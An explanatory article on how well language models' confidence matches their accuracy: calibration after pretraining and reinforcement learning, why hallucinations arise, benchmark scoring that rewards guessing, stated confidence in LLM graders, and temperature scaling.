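Lettered multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights from the AI company Anthropic. The models had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The largest ones were well calibrated on a wide range of questions when the prompt listed the options with their letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

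To extend this to open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability of "true" is again the probability of a single choice, but it now concerns the answer's meaning rather than its wording. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, and less so without them. The models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. They judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also included several of their other answers to the same question.

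Companies usually train a pretrained model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two calibration plots.

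Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration in models trained on human preferences, but temperature scaling made those models fairly well calibrated again on several tests. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the options, so this result suggests that the training had mainly exaggerated the differences between options that the model already ranked sensibly.

### Why rewards favour one answer

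The next-token loss is a negative log-likelihood, so a model minimises it by giving each continuation its true probability. A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, on questions like it, the model's favourite is right 70% of the time. If the model gives its favourite with probability q, and a right answer earns one point, the average reward is

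0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is 0.58 at q = 0.7 and 0.70 at q = 1. It is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer, so its token probabilities no longer show the 0.7. Rewarding answers that people prefer has the same effect if people prefer one answer more often than the other.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The first was only pretrained. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, which still uses the next-token loss. The third went through both of these stages and then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a loss that isn't a proper scoring rule. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. So in this family of models, further training alone did not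 cause the significant miscalibration, which appeared when the loss changed.

### When meanings are calibrated too

The next-token loss doesn't refer to meanings, so it isn't obvious why the 0.80 for Paris should match how often such answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by considering a miscalibrated model. Suppose that on some group of questions it gives its most probable meaning 70%, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Making every string with that meaning a little less probable would reduce the loss. With two possible meanings, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the part of the loss that comes from choosing between them from 0.696 to 0.673. A well-trained model should already include such an easy improvement. They prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss.

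Whether training finds these adjustments is less certain. To make all answers that mean Paris less probable, the network has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. It therefore needs an internal estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is that its answer will be Paris, though it doesn't need to know the correct answer. Such an estimate is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a maths problem that the model solves in writing, because written reasoning is useful precisely when the network couldn't have predicted the result without it.

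The theory thus predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction after training on rewards or when the model reasons in writing. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only part of the argument, so much of the support comes from their experiments. They ran more than 650, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two factual sets and two maths sets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level). "Instruct" models in the table are those trained further to follow instructions.

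| Model | Answer in a word or a sentence | Written reasoning on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Pretrained models with fewer than a billion weights were as well calibrated as far larger ones, whereas in the multiple-choice results, larger models were better calibrated. One possible reason is that choosing a letter also requires following the question's format, which small models may do badly.

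To test the mechanism more directly, the team added a small set of weights to pretrained Qwen models and trained those weights to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the original model's answers. On GSM8K, the models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess whether a model is likely to be calibrated on questions that haven't been labelled with them.

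The underconfidence after written reasoning depends partly on whether one scores the most common answer or a single attempt. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem end in the right answer, and the other 20 end in many different wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 0.60. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, so 0.60 is far too low as a confidence in that answer. But it is correct for a user who receives only one attempt, which has a 60% chance of being right.

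Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why pretrained language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training past that point, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues where the test loss rose while the classification error kept falling.

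The mechanism relies on questions that resemble the pretraining text. If most of that text repeats a popular misconception, the next-token loss rewards giving it a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they gave the model lettered options that included the true answer.

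### Calibrated probabilities and false statements

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't stop a language model from making false statements. Suppose a person's birthday isn't in a model's training data. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. If it samples a date and states it, the statement will be wrong about 364 times out of 365, and the wording won't show that it was a guess.

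Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each answer looked like a fact on its own, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for them. Imagine using a model to sort statements into true and false, where half the statements are true and half are random errors. The model calls a statement true if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Then

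error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares how often real text and the model's own text exceed the threshold. For birthdays that the training data never mention, a model can only call every date false, so it sorts half the statements wrongly. There is one true date for every 364 false ones, and δ is zero if the model gives all dates the same probability. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997, almost the same as the earlier 364 in 365.

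In a related result, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many other facts the data missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts, or replies such as "I don't know".

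A language model can also give a wrong answer when it has all the information it needs. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out in its written reasoning and counted correctly.

The formula also implies that a model that never makes false statements must have a large δ wherever some facts can't be learned. An extreme example is a model that always replies "I don't know". It is miscalibrated as a description of the training text, since people rarely write "I don't know" after "was born on". A model must therefore lose some of this kind of calibration to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the argument, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

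### Scoring that rewards guessing

Further training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

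A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy.

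They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have had to reject the change.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. When the questions included the rule, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

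These comparisons show that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not how much of a model's overconfidence comes from developers optimising for such scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

### Asking the model for a number

A model can also state its confidence in words or figures. This statement is part of the generated text and need not match the token probabilities. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the two in seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion weights. Each model judged whether students' science answers met a marking criterion and replied "yes" or "no".

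The team measured confidence in three ways. For the token probability, they added up the probabilities of all spellings of the chosen verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes". For the stated confidence, they asked the model for a number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to 0 to 1. For self-consistency, they drew five replies and took the share that agreed with the majority. The table averages the results over three collections of student answers. The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

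| Confidence measure | Small models: ECE | Small models: AUROC | Large models: ECE | Large models: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.197 | 58% | 0.142 | 63% |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 57% | 0.242 | 64% |
| Agreement of five replies | 0.240 | 57% | 0.221 | 55% |

The stated number was the best calibrated, in line with earlier work by Tian and colleagues (2023) on models trained with human feedback. But the large models' token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones just as well. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used all the scores without correction, and temperature scaling might remove much of the stated number's advantage in calibration. Some of the models also write out their reasoning before the verdict, which would push the verdict's token probability towards 1.

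All three measures overstated the models' accuracy. Of the stated numbers and token probabilities together, 86% were above 0.8, but only about 70% to 78% of the answers were correct. All five replies agreed in 89.5% of cases, which puts average agreement at about 0.97, but accuracy was only 74%. The replies agree completely if the model makes the same mistake every time, as can happen in an ensemble whose networks share a weakness.

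More reasoning had no consistent effect on the stated numbers. The table compares two versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Student answers | Reasoning version: accuracy | Reasoning version: ECE | Standard version: accuracy | Standard version: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, chemistry | 77.5% | 0.142 | 71.7% | 0.197 |
| Short, science | 76.4% | 0.161 | 78.7% | 0.126 |
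| Short, electronics | 72.1% | 0.198 | 74.5% | 0.132 |

Reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on the long answers and worsened both on the short ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the best calibrated model with an average ECE of 0.100, hardly changed when the team varied how much it reasoned.

Even the most useful combination of model and data would let a school skip checking only 19.5% of the answers, if it accepted at most 5% wrong verdicts among those it didn't check. The comparison also covers only yes-or-no marking. A stated number may be less reliable on open questions, where a model has to judge its own answer.

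### When providers withhold token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Some providers of closed models return no token probabilities, and others return only those of the few most probable tokens.

A short list of token probabilities is enough for some purposes. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues needed only the 20 most probable tokens to compare "yes" with "no". A user who has probabilities but no logits can still apply temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro point out that dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T (taking its square root when T = 2) and rescaling the results to add up to one.

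A user who can't see token probabilities can still ask the model for its confidence as a number or compare its answers to a repeated question, as Kalai and colleagues did with the four closed models. How much the repeated answers vary depends on the temperature at which the provider generates text. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives the first answer 94% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it gives the same answer every time, however close the original probabilities were.
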